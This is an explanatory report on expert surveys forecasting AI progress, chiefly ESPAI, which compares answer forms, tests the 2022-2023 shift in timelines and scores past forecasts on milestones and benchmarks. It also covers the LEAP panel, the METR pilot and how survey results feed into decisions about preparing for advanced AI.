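Grace and colleagues tested the changes between 2022 and 2023 using only answers from the fixed-probabilities form. People given that form state directly how many years it will take to reach a 50% chance. For everyone else, analysts have to infer that number from a curve.

The analysts used Yuen's test, which sets aside an equal share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest:

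t = (M₁ − M₂) / √(d₁ + d₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the trimmed averages for the two rounds, and d₁ and d₂ are the squares of their standard errors. Trimming keeps a few answers of "never" from dominating the averages. The test gave p = 0.0001 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and p = 0.0052 for full automation of labor (FAOL). If nothing had changed between the rounds, differences at least this large would appear in about 1 in 10,000 comparisons for HLMI and 1 in 190 for FAOL.

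These results make it very unlikely that the organisers happened to draw a more optimistic sample from an unchanged population, but they can't show why the population's answers changed. The p-values could be just as small if the survey had begun to attract a different kind of researcher.

The test also leaves out half the respondents. For HLMI, though, the fixed-years group's forecast moved in the same direction. In 2023 it reached 50% after 34 years, three years sooner than the 2022 forecast for both forms combined. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2022, so its own figure that year must have been more than 37 years. The fixed-years forecast therefore fell by more than three years, but the published figures don't show how much more.

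A different mix of the two forms can't explain the fall either, because any mix of the 2023 answers would have reached 50% within 34 years.

### People, wording and analysis

The four publication venues added in 2023 probably didn't cause the fall. Grace and colleagues found that authors from those venues gave HLMI and FAOL dates close to those given by authors from the two original venues, NeurIPS and ICML. Nearly all of the 13-year and 48-year falls would remain if the 2023 survey were restricted to the original two.

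This check compares two groups in the same year. The NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2023 were not all the same people who had published there before the 2022 survey, and turnover can change the average forecast even if no individual's forecast changes. Turnover probably wasn't the main cause of the change between surveys, because time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023. If newcomers and veterans give similar dates, replacing some veterans with newcomers won't move the average much.

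A change in the regional mix of respondents is also unlikely to explain the 13-year difference. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI dates 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even a rise in their share from 0% to 100% would not account for all 13 years. If the gap had been 44 years, as it was between Asia and North America in 2016, their share would have had to rise by about 30 percentage points.

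Nonresponse bias is harder to rule out, but if it is constant, it doesn't affect the difference between rounds. It could explain the fall only if respondents had become much less representative between 2022 and 2023, while the response rate dropped only from 17% to 15%.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, and the definitions of HLMI and FAOL stayed the same. But the same words can bring different things to mind in different years. Someone who read "unaided machines" in summer 2022 had probably never used a chatbot that could write a passable essay, and by October 2023 many respondents used one at work. If this changed their forecasts, it is partly a matter of definition whether they changed their minds or answered a different question.

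The main steps of the analysis were also the same in both rounds, with gamma curves averaged year by year. Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues combined their 2019 answers by taking the median shape and median scale parameters of the gamma curves and drawing one curve from them. They had planned to average the probabilities, as ESPAI does, but switched because earlier research had found the median method more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The median method gave 2060 for the 2019 answers and 2058 for the 2016 answers, a shift of two years later. Comparing their 2060 with ESPAI's published 2016 result of 2061 would instead suggest a shift of one year earlier.

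After these checks, a real change of opinion among publishing researchers is the best explanation for most of the drop in 2023. ChatGPT is one plausible cause. Sarma and colleagues describe the two surveys as just one year apart, but the gap was about 15 months. In that time, researchers also saw two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and the first serious efforts by governments to regulate AI. Because one survey came before all these events and the other came after, nobody can work out how much each event contributed.

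### The 2024 round

AI Impacts has published results from a fourth round of ESPAI, which it had promised in October 2025. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the dates moved earlier again. The announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL and no results by answer form, so this round can't yet be added to the table above. AI Impacts lists no later round.

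The announcement calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since ESPAI had more respondents (2,778) in 2023. AI Impacts invited tens of thousands of people in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 8% replied, roughly half the 2023 rate. A change in who responded is therefore a more serious alternative explanation for any change in forecasts between 2023 and 2024 than it was for the earlier drop.

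AI Impacts planned to switch to Adamczewski's code after 2023, so a fair comparison would run both years' answers through the same version of that code and report the change separately for each form.

### Following the same people

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people twice, so new respondents can't cause the change. It can also measure a change with fewer people. If answers vary equally in both rounds, with standard deviation σ, and people's two answers have correlation ρ, the squared standard error of the average change is:

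panel of n people: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

two separate samples of n people: 2σ² / n

If a panel of 49 people answered both surveys and their answers had a correlation of 0.8, the panel would measure a change as precisely as two separate samples of 245 people each. If the correlation were zero, the panel would be no more precise than two separate samples of 49.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the team could match and use. The 49 respondents' combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. Repeating their 2016 answers would have moved it by about three years, so the other 11 years would have to come from changed answers.

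That change may have been due to chance. The team used randomisation tests to estimate how often randomly reshuffled data would produce a distance between the two forecasts as large as the one observed. They measured distance by the area between the curves from 2019 to 2080 and by the widest vertical gap. They found no significant shift in the panel's combined forecast with these tests or their additional ones. The movement towards later dates also appeared only among the 22 people who were given the fixed-years form.

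The panel wasn't quite typical either. Of those who replied, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers who studied in Asia tend to give earlier dates, which may be why the panel started out slightly more sceptical than the full 2016 sample. Having fewer of them can't have created a shift among the people who stayed. But if their forecasts were getting earlier in those years, the panel's results would largely not have shown it.

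In summer 2025 and in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Both surveys asked about 2040, so the target year didn't move with the survey date. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both surveys.

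| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved up from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These results show known individuals changing their answers, which ESPAI can't show. But the answers concern the size of AI's effects, and converting them into years would be a mistake.

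Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% moved by one level or less. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small net rise. Some of the movement may come from people who had no settled view and made a new guess each time. The institute could estimate how much of it does by repeating the question after two weeks, when little about AI would have changed.

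A panel's results can be misleading as people drop out, because the average change describes only those who stayed. People who keep answering surveys about AI every month may follow the news more closely and revise their views more often. The institute's report on the comparison doesn't give the number of original panelists missing by the eighth survey. Comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether the two groups started out alike.

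Taking part can also change people's forecasts. By spring 2026 LEAP had questioned its members about robotics, the economy, security and AI research, and months of making such estimates may lead them to think differently from colleagues who haven't. Members can also read the panel's published results, which may make their forecasts more similar. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 of a level to 0.17 over the nine months, perhaps because the superforecasters deferred to the experts, or because both groups saw the same systems improve. To separate these explanations, the institute could recruit new experts in the same way as the existing ones and give both sets of experts the same survey in the same month.

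## What forecasts that have come due show about accuracy

The earliest date in the fixed-years form of the 2016 ESPAI survey was ten years ahead. That date passed in mid-2026, so analysts can now start to check which answer form came closer to what happened. They can't yet check the 50% dates for HLMI or full automation of labor, so the evidence comes from narrower events, such as games, benchmarks and mathematical problems.

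### How to score each form

Analysts can score a probability for a fixed date as soon as the date has passed:

squared error = (p − o)²

A forecast's score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event has happened by the date and 0 if it hasn't. Zero is a perfect score. Forecasters call the average over many forecasts the Brier score. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone with a Brier score above 0.25 would have done better to answer 50% every time.

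A date for a fixed probability needs a different rule, the quantile loss:

quantile loss = τ × (y − q) if the event happens in year q or later

quantile loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the event happens before year q

The scoring rule penalizes a 10% date by 0.9 for each year the event comes before it and by 0.1 for each year the event comes after it. Respondents therefore get the best expected score by naming the year by which they think the event has a 10% chance of happening.

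These two scores can't be compared directly, because one is in squared probabilities and the other in years. The quantile loss also can't be calculated for events that haven't happened, because it depends on the year they happen. Leaving those events out would favour early forecasts, since only the events that came soon would count.

Turning both kinds of answer into curves solves both problems. Let F(t) be the forecast curve, and let O(t) be 0 until the event happens and 1 afterwards. If T years have passed since the survey:

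common score = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ [F(t) − O(t)]² dt

This is the squared error averaged over every moment since the survey. It also works for an event that hasn't happened, because O(t) then stays at 0.

One ESPAI task was to write readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the first success to 2021, five years after the 2016 survey. The example below joins each group's median answers with straight lines, starting from 0% at the time of the survey.

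| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Median answers in 2016 | 10% in 3 years, 50% in 10, 90% in 20 | 50% in 10 years, 79% in 20, 90% in 50 |
| Score under the form's own rule | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2; 0.5 × 5 = 2.5; 0.1 × 15 = 1.5; average 1.4 years | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 for the 10-year answer |
| Common score, 2016 to 2026 | 0.216 | 0.208 |

The fixed-years form does slightly better here, but its score depends on a guess about the years before the tenth, which nobody asked that group about. An exponential curve that also reaches 50% in the tenth year would score 0.196. In this example, the choice of curve affects the score more than the choice of form.

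### ESPAI tasks that people can now judge

ESPAI asked when each task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs "could implement it in less than a year" if it wanted to. A public success therefore shows that the task was feasible up to a year earlier. The lack of one is only weak evidence that a task is infeasible, because the labs may not have tried. A task that nobody has done by December 2026 could still turn out to have been feasible in mid-2026, if a lab does it by mid-2027.

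The table gives the forecast year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of seven tasks. The dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are medians of respondents' answers, and the dates from the 2023 survey come from averaged curves.

| Wording | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", given only a specification and examples | 2026 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | 2021 |
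| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2019 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2019 (disputable) |
| "Write an essay for a high-school history class"; it must "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2023 | 2025 | 2033 or earlier | 2023 (disputed) |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2020 | 2024 | 2033 or earlier | Not by early 2023 (disputable) |
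| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a mathematics contest for students | 2051 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier | 2026 at the latest |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today"; the AI must also come up with the theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Between 2033 and 2047 | Partly met in 2026 |
| Given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | Not asked | After 2047 | 2026 |

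In 2019 the program Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series of Poker champion. Alexander's three judges accepted this as meeting the poker milestone, though beating strong players at one table is not quite the same as winning a large tournament. Alexander also counts the history essay milestone as met in 2023, but Levermore (2023) judged that February that AI could not yet meet it.

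The Angry Birds forecast shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the word "feasible". In 2016 the median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players within six years, and neither Alexander nor Levermore found a success by early 2023. The forecast's squared error is 0.81 if the task was infeasible in 2022, but 0.01 if a leading lab could have done it and had no interest in Angry Birds.

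The mathematics forecasts were much too late. Todd reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems, in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Systems this strong can surely match the best students in the Putnam competition. It is less clear that they meet the theorem milestone, because solving known problems doesn't show that an AI can choose theorems worth proving. The last task rules out human help once the AI has the list, so whether a proof counts depends on how people used the system.

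According to Todd, the median date for solving such a problem in the 2024 ESPAI round was about 2054. That is 28 years too late, which gives a quantile loss of 14 years for the 50% date.

### Why the 2016 answers looked better than the 2022 answers

When Alexander checked the 2016 median forecasts in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later. The 2022 medians did far worse over a much shorter period. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

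Some of those nine had already happened when the 2022 survey went out, which may have confused respondents. ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out three months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the median forecasts had put four, five, five, nine and ten years away. The predicted order in which tasks would be achieved also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

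Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds right for how hard a task seems, giving about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and fifty for a hard one. If they use the same waits in every round, the forecasts will look excellent when the medium tasks are five to ten years away and terrible when they are months away. Luck would then explain much of the good 2016 result. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the predicted dates moved a median of three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would mean respondents kept the same dates, and six years, which would mean they kept the same waits.

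Levermore scored the 2016 fixed-probabilities medians for all 32 narrow tasks and got a Brier score of 0.21. By Levermore's count, respondents had expected about nine successes by early 2023, and ten had occurred. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures), and dividing by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts between tasks gave 0.31, though Levermore tried only one random shuffle.

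Ten of the 32 tasks (31%) were achieved, and someone who had given every task a 31% chance would have scored the same 0.21 that respondents did. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so respondents deserve credit for the overall pace, but their forecasts for individual tasks added almost no accuracy beyond that. Levermore thought that rounding down to the nearest stated probability had unfairly hurt the score. Using straight lines between the answers instead gives about 0.22, so rounding wasn't the problem.

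Judging a single task differently can also change the score. One commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's post, considered the task of explaining an AI's moves in a computer game achieved, partly because ChatGPT could explain its chess moves until it began making impossible ones. Rejudging this task and one about Starcraft raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The Starcraft forecast rounded to 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is judged achieved, so the whole change came from the task about explaining moves.

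### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two forms' accuracy. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because none of their dates had arrived by 2023.

The medians that AI Impacts published for 2016 now allow a rough comparison of the two forms. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median time to a 50% chance on the fixed-probabilities form was exactly ten years. The fixed-years form asked for the probability at ten years, so both forms give a forecast for mid-2026 without a fitted curve. The median probability on the fixed-years form was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

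The fixed-probabilities form always scores 0.25 on these tasks, because all its forecasts are 50%, while the fixed-years form can do better or worse. Both Levermore and Alexander judged six of the tasks achieved by early 2023, including the Python task, transcribing speech in a noisy room and answering open-ended factual questions. The other nine include assembling any LEGO set, getting a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over five kilometres and writing a song good enough for the US Top 40.

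| Tasks counted | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| The six achieved by early 2023 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| All 15, if none of the other nine was feasible by mid-2026 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| All 15, if all of the other nine were feasible by mid-2026 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Which form was more accurate depends on the nine tasks that are hardest to judge. The fixed-years form would be slightly more accurate, with a score of 0.23, if three of them were feasible by mid-2026 (voice recordings that experts can't tell from an actor's, convincing imitations of Taylor Swift, and a Top 40 song) and the other six were not. If the five-kilometre race were feasible too, the fixed-probabilities form would be more accurate. Two of the six "achieved" tasks are also in doubt, because Alexander marks them as achieved in one table and not achieved in another.

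The published medians come from small groups and don't show how much individual forecasts varied. The open data that Grace and colleagues released for 2022 and 2023, with about 250 answers per task in 2023, would allow a better test. An analyst could fit a curve to each person's answers, calculate the common score for each curve up to the present, and compare the average scores of the two randomly assigned groups. To allow for chance, the analyst should resample tasks as well as people, because everyone who forecast a task is scored against the same outcome.

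For now, this test would rely heavily on the fitted curves. The earliest dates on the fixed-years forms were 2032 and 2033, so every score before then would come from a part of the curve covering years those respondents were not asked about. The analyst would also have to remove tasks that were already feasible at the time of the survey, since the curves start at 0%.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

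Forecasts about benchmarks are easier to check than forecasts about ESPAI's tasks because benchmarks have published scores. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, from a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents did.

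| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
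| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The survey's design may have contributed to the revenue error. The survey gave respondents a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

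Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians' average squared error was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. The public did about as badly as the superforecasters, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%. They were right that AI would not yet have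 a large effect on employment or economic output.

Todd did not score the groups with a formal rule, and different questions might have changed their ranking. Todd also belongs to the LEAP panel and acknowledges some poor forecasts, such as a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists to forecast the record for METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of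 the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

Superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts on this question. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. So their underestimates of AI in 2025 don't mean they will always predict the slowest progress.

The LEAP panel did better than ESPAI on famous mathematics problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The summary by Sarma and colleagues omits the wording about helping, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) includes. Scoring the outcome as yes gives squared errors of 0.16 for the median, 0.04 for the upper quartile and 0.49 for the lower.

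But a forecast for 2040 can score fairly well even if the expected timing was badly wrong. If the annual chance was constant, a 60% chance over 15 years implies about a 6% chance in the first year, and the first solution came at roughly that time. The question also differed from ESPAI's in wording, date and respondents, so the better result doesn't show that LEAP's design is more accurate.

A forecast of whether an event will happen by 2040 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened. Scoring only the long-range questions with known answers can therefore also mislead, because every answer is yes and the highest probabilities score best.

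### Correlated outcomes and the automation of all work

Thirty-two ESPAI tasks do not provide 32 independent tests of a survey design. One advance in language models can make essays, translation and programming feasible at once, as ChatGPT did for Alexander's five milestones. If the outcomes of n tasks have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information on the average error as this many independent tasks:

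effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between tasks (ρ) were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, 32 tasks would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Adding tasks would hardly increase this effective number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. Surveying more people wouldn't increase it at all, since they would all be forecasting the same few technical surprises.

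Progress in 2025 and 2026 was faster than most people expected, so any design that produced earlier dates now looks more accurate. The fixed-probabilities form usually produces earlier dates than the fixed-years form, so it would look more accurate even if its respondents knew no more about AI. Slow progress would have favored the fixed-years form in the same way. To correct for this, analysts could check whether a form gave higher probabilities to the tasks AI achieved than to those it didn't. On the fixed-years form, the 2016 forecasts for mid-2026 averaged 48% for the six tasks achieved by early 2023 and 39% for the other nine. This difference is small but in the right direction, and it doesn't depend on how fast AI progressed overall. The fixed-probabilities form gave all 15 tasks the same 50% date, so these tasks can't be used to tell whether it does any better.

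The general forecasts from 2016 have been tested once. The median fixed-years respondent gave HLMI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, and it did not arrive, so the squared error was 0.0001. The test was far too easy, because someone who expected HLMI in 2045 and someone who expected it in 2145 could both have given that answer.

Accuracy on narrow tasks may not carry over to HLMI. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts have no track record of predicting general intelligence, and Levermore found no evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so in the long term. ESPAI's mathematics forecasts illustrate the difficulty. The 2023 forecasts put HLMI before the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, but such a problem was solved in 2026, more than 20 years before the forecast HLMI date. Perhaps AI is progressing much faster than respondents expected,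 in which case the HLMI date should be much earlier too. Or perhaps they overestimated how hard mathematics is for machines compared with, say, wiring a house, in which case the HLMI date should barely change.

Epoch AI has similar doubts about benchmarks. RE-Bench is meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but its tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely run in parallel. Real projects can involve millions of lines of code. People can predict a benchmark score correctly and still disagree about what it means for jobs. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

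## Survey designs for robust estimates and for decisions

Suppose a government office can spend 15 units now on preparing for HLMI. If HLMI arrives within ten years, the preparation avoids a loss of 100 units, and otherwise it achieves nothing. If p is the chance of HLMI within ten years, then:

expected gain from preparing = 100p − 15

Preparing pays if p is above 15%. The costs are invented for illustration, and real preparation would seldom prevent a whole loss or be useless if the event came late. The probabilities come from the raw 2023 ESPAI answers that Adamczewski published:

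| Figure the office uses | Chance within ten years | Expected gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed years, median | 10% | −5 | Wait |
| HLMI, fixed years, mean | 18.3% | +3.3 | Prepare |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities, straight line between medians | about 23% | about +8 | Prepare |
| FAOL, fixed years, median | 0% | −15 | Wait |
| FAOL, fixed years, mean | 6% | −9 | Wait |

The first two rows use the same answers, so the difference between them isn't due to who happened to reply. With 837 respondents, the margin of error on the 18.3% is at most 2.6 percentage points, so even the low end is above the threshold.

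An office that considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean here rather than the median. The expected gain rises linearly with p, so the gain at the mean probability equals the average of the gains implied by each respondent's answer.

No such argument settles which answer form to use, and the choice between HLMI and FAOL depends on which event would cause the loss. The office needs to see the whole range of forecasts across designs and check whether its threshold lies inside it. Preparation that cost 5 units would be worthwhile under all three HLMI figures, while preparation that cost 30 would be worthwhile under none.

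At a cost of 15 units, the office could choose the option with the smaller worst-case loss, but its choice would still depend on which survey questions it counts. On the HLMI figures alone, preparing would lose 5 units if 10% is right, while waiting would forgo about 8 if 23% is right, so the office should prepare. If it also takes the FAOL median of 0% seriously, preparing could lose 15, so it should wait.

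Adamczewski recommends that short summaries give two points on the probability curve instead of one median year. That conveys the uncertainty better, but an office with a ten-year horizon still has to guess the probability of transformative AI within ten years.

### What could improve the forecasts

Sarma and colleagues note that surveys and forecasting platforms lack standard question formats, and that researchers have no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the technology, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. They add that annual surveys may be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s.

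Their report shows why standard definitions would help. It compares FAOL with a machine that can "carry out most human professions", and calls that HLMI when it describes ESPAI's 69-year gap. That wording comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey, not from ESPAI. (RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting and that its researchers checked the text.)

Forecasters have several possible remedies, only some of which anyone has tried on technology:

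| Remedy | Experience so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to wordings, with separate results | Standard in ESPAI | Fewer answers to each wording |
| Both answer forms, then reconciliation | Borrowed from health research | Nearly twice as many timing questions |
| Concrete milestones | Common in AI surveys | A narrower event than the one people care about |
| Near-term questions linked to long-term ones | A related method checked against energy costs | The assumed link may be wrong |
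| Conditional questions | Used for energy technologies and piloted for AI | More questions and more inconsistent answers |
| Written reasons and feedback | Some evidence from health and technology forecasting | Time, and less independent opinions |
| Weighting by past performance | Borrowed mainly from risk analysis, geopolitics and social science | Many test questions with known answers |
| Structured protocols | Borrowed from engineering and medicine, recently applied to AI risk | Hours of each expert's time |

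### Different wordings and both answer forms

Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings measures a framing effect but doesn't remove it. AI Impacts did this for questions about extinction as well as timing. In 2023, four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes gave medians of 5% or 10%, which varied much less than the HLMI and FAOL dates. Readers can see how much the wording matters only if the organisers publish the result for each version.

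METR (2026) took a similar approach when it asked people how much AI tools helped their work, with one question about speed and three about the value of what they produced. METR regards surveys as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence, because respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Asking a question in several ways can reveal that difficulty, but averaging the answers won't necessarily correct for it.

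Surveys could go further by giving each person both answer forms, as health researchers have done to compare elicitation formats. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, invited 27 clinical experts to estimate the same quantities by two methods. They noted that little research showed whether any method was more useful than another. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* had all the experts use the two formats in the same order, which it lists as a limitation.

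If a survey shows respondents where their answers conflict, organisers should let them leave the conflict unresolved and should report how many do. Otherwise, people with no settled view could look more certain than they are.

### Milestones and near-term questions

A concrete milestone leaves less room for interpretation, and analysts can score the forecast when the date comes. But it can also change the forecast, because a narrow test is usually easier to satisfy than the broad concept behind it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that this is one reason prediction platforms, which need verifiable criteria, give earlier dates for artificial general intelligence than expert surveys do.

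A survey can keep the broad event and ask about a near-term test alongside it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, tried this in its Foretell project. Researchers described three scenarios for technology and security over the next five years, broke each into near-term predictors and chose metrics for them. A crowd forecast the metrics, and the researchers compared those forecasts with projections from historical data.

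In another project, CSET divided people by whether they expected relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley to improve. Those who did also forecast higher revenue for large technology companies and more valuable defence contracts. The two groups mostly agreed on how such factors would affect the relationship, except that nearly half of the optimists, and none of the others, thought a stronger technology sector would improve relations. A single question about the relationship would not have shown why the groups disagreed.

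For AI, *Artificial Canaries* (2021) proposes asking experts to identify early warning signs of progress towards HLMI. The difficulty is knowing whether a sign really predicts the later event, but a survey can at least ask respondents what they think the connection is. Let q be the chance that AI passes some test by 2028, a the chance of HLMI within ten years if it does, and b the chance if it doesn't:

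p = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose q is 40%, a is 35% and b is 5%. The overall chance of HLMI is 17%, so preparing now has an expected gain of 2 units. If the office waits for the test and prepares only after a pass, its expected gain is 8 units (0.4 × (35 − 15)), assuming that HLMI won't arrive before the test and that late preparation still works. Under those assumptions, the near-term question is more useful to the office than a slightly more precise estimate of p.

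Energy forecasters have tested the related idea of asking experts about things they can judge well and calculating the rest. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then used these ratings to estimate how quickly costs would fall as production grew. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

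The overlap is encouraging, although wide ranges make it more likely. The approach is also hard to copy for AI, because energy researchers have decades of cost data linking complexity to falling prices, while nobody has comparable data linking what AI researchers observe today to the year when machines can do everything.

A simple trend projection may be more accurate than expert forecasts where a good measure exists. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts of energy technology costs, made as of various past years, against actual costs in 2019. The ranges forecast by models based on deployment or the passage of time contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.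 AI survey researchers should therefore publish a trend projection beside the expert forecast for any near-term measure, without assuming that either is unbiased.

### Conditional questions and the METR pilot

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions in their 2025 pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The main question was whether "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

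Effective compute combines spending on computing with improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold. The definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of two very different models to decide whether they have the same performance.

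| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The extreme outcomes included global energy use halving or doubling in a year and an increased risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. Both groups gave higher forecasts for these outcomes when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but their forecasts still differed. The groups therefore disagreed much more about what rapid progress would do than about whether it would happen.

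Participants also judged how much particular test results would change their forecasts. AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would hardly have changed them, because many participants already expected that result by 2027. Success on month-long projects would have changed the superforecasters' forecasts much more. Such judgments can help funders decide which new tests to fund.

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The median forecasts support this only for the case where AI succeeds. If both groups had given success a 30% chance, for example, the formula above implies that failure would leave the superforecasters at about 4% and the experts at nearly 20%, a wider gap than before. The 30% is only an illustration, and medians needn't follow the formula exactly, but the pilot would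 have been more informative if it had reported forecasts conditional on each result.

A sample of eight is too small to measure what AI experts think. Even if the eight experts had been chosen at random, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. The organisers instead invited people with technical experience in AI or experience in forecasting it, and METR acknowledges that the participants don't represent AI experts in general. Answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so one more participant could have changed some of the medians substantially.

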